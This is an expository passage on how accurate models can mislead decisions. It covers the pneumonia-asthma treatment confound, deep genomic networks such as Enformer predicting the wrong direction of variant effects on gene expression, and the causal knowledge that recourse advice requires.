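Collider bias is not the only reason a correct prediction can lead to bad advice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical case, in which the cause was the treatment that patients received. In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a different model, which learned readable rules from the same data, associated asthma with a lower risk of dying.

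The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem in the neural network, but they chose logistic regression instead because they feared the network had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

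Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some pairwise interactions on data about 14,199 patients. Asthma also lowered this model's predicted risk, but this time the effect was a separate term that a doctor could inspect and change.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, that 20% would die without it, and that 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. A model trained on the records correctly learns that asthma is associated with a lower risk, 5% instead of 10%. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of this prediction, their risk would rise from 5% to 20%.

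The negative sign may even be causally correct under the hospital's existing practice, since having asthma might lower a pneumonia patient's risk of death by leading to better care. But the hospital was deciding whom to admit, so it needed to know the effect of treatment, which is 15 percentage points for the asthma patients in this example. A causal graph with an arrow from asthma to death but no treatment variable would not reveal the problem. Neither would any attribution method, although a faithful one could have shown a doctor the suspicious sign.

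### Genetic variants and the direction of gene expression

Doctors found the asthma effect suspicious because they knew the disease. In genetics, researchers can check more systematically by comparing thousands of predicted directions with measurements. A variant is a place where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter, and it can raise or lower a gene's expression, which is the amount of the gene's product that a cell makes. Enformer, a deep network released in 2021, predicts a gene's expression from about 197,000 letters of DNA around the start of the gene. Its human training data came from one reference genome, so it learned from differences between genes, not between people.

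Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, gave Enformer the DNA of 839 people and compared its predictions with gene expression in their brain tissue. Predictions for the reference genome had a correlation of 0.58 with average expression across genes, but the correlation across people for a single gene averaged 0.01. Predictions were significantly related to expression across people for 598 of 6,825 genes, but for 195 of these (33%), people with higher predicted expression tended to have lower actual expression.

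Sasse and colleagues used attribution to find the source of the errors. They changed single letters of DNA and recorded how the output changed, which is occlusion applied to a sequence. For 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants accounted for most of the predicted differences between people. In the genes with reversed predictions, the signs of these variants' attributions almost always disagreed with the measured associations, so the attributions were a poor guide to the biology even though they described the network well.

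A gene's activity can't change the DNA a person inherited, so reverse causation is ruled out even though these measurements are not controlled experiments. But a variant may be associated with expression only because people inherit it together with a neighbouring variant that affects expression. Sasse and colleagues therefore also looked at 184 genes with a known causal variant, and Enformer's predictions were in the wrong direction for 80 of them.

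Other networks have the same problem as Enformer. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) tested four networks on 421 people. For each network, the average correlation between predicted and measured expression across people was close to zero. For a given gene, the strength of the correlation was more consistent between networks than whether it was positive or negative. The networks seem to detect that a variant affects expression without reliably predicting whether it raises or lowers it.

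PrediXcan, a much simpler method, fits a separate linear model for each gene to data from many people. In Sasse and colleagues' test, all of its significant predictions had the right direction. But its weights aren't necessarily causal, because PrediXcan can predict a gene's expression from a variant that doesn't affect it but is usually inherited with one that does. The prediction may then fail in a population where the two variants occur together less often.

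More recent work trains the networks on personal genomes as well. *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* (He, Palamuttam and Danko, 2025) reports that this helps networks predict the effects of variants. For gene expression, the gains have so far been confined to genes in the training data. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) raised Enformer's average correlation across new people from 0.06 to 0.28 for genes it had trained on, about the same as the linear models. Correlations for 670 other genes did not improve, and many remained negative. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* (2026) also reports that the gains extend to new people but not to new genes.

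Enformer's predictions for the gene GSTM3 were negatively correlated with measured expression (−0.49). In *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network on personal genomes, and its predictions for GSTM3 had the right direction. Attributions near the likely causal variant highlighted a short sequence that matches the binding site of the protein HLF. In the network, this sequence lowers predicted expression, and the variant disrupts it. This is a specific causal hypothesis that a laboratory could test by editing the site.

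Spiro and colleagues' network also did no better on genes outside its training data. Their results were somewhat better for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that is easier to predict than gene expression. Networks trained on the reference genome again predicted the direction of effects poorly, but training on personal data from 100,000 regions slightly improved methylation predictions in regions outside the training data.

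Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that the failures come from the training data. People's genomes differ in few places and in highly correlated ways, so a network can predict well from coarse associations without learning the rules that govern expression. They recommend training on experiments that deliberately change DNA and measure the result. Rastogi and colleagues tried a version of this by adding the measured effects of more than 200,000 variants to the training data, but it did not help. Those experiments used DNA fragments of only 200 letters, outside their normal place in the genome, so the result doesn't rule out the approach. It does suggest that experimental data must resemble the setting where the network will be used.

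### What advice needs beyond an attribution

Anyone who offers recourse, or advice on getting a better decision from a model, has to specify whether the advice should change only the decision or also the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment partly from whether an applicant has a savings account, because careful people tend to have one. Opening an account may get an applicant the loan, but it won't make her more able to repay it. If many applicants follow the advice, the account will stop being a sign of careful habits, and the bank will probably retrain the model.

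Advice also has to name an action, and an action rarely changes only one input. Suppose the bank's score is income minus 0.2 times debt, both in thousands of dollars. An applicant can raise her score by borrowing, even though debt has a negative weight. If she borrows $10,000 for training that raises her income by $4,000, her score changes by 4 − 0.2 · 10 = +2. No attribution for the current prediction includes the training's effect on her income.

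Once someone has estimated how an action would change all the inputs it affects, they can run the model on the new values to see whether the decision would change. Martin and Haufe note that several researchers have used causal graphs in this way, so that the suggested changes are consistent with how the features influence one another.

Changing the real outcome also requires knowing how an action affects it. A randomised experiment estimates this effect most directly. If a hospital assigned some patients to a treatment at random, differences between the groups could not come from the doctors' choice of whom to treat. When an experiment would be unethical, such as one that withheld intensive care from asthma patients, researchers can instead compare similar patients who received different treatments. This works only if they have measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the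 outcome. If hospitals sent nearly every asthma patient to intensive care, the records contain very few asthma patients who did not receive it, and training a more accurate model on the same records would not add more.
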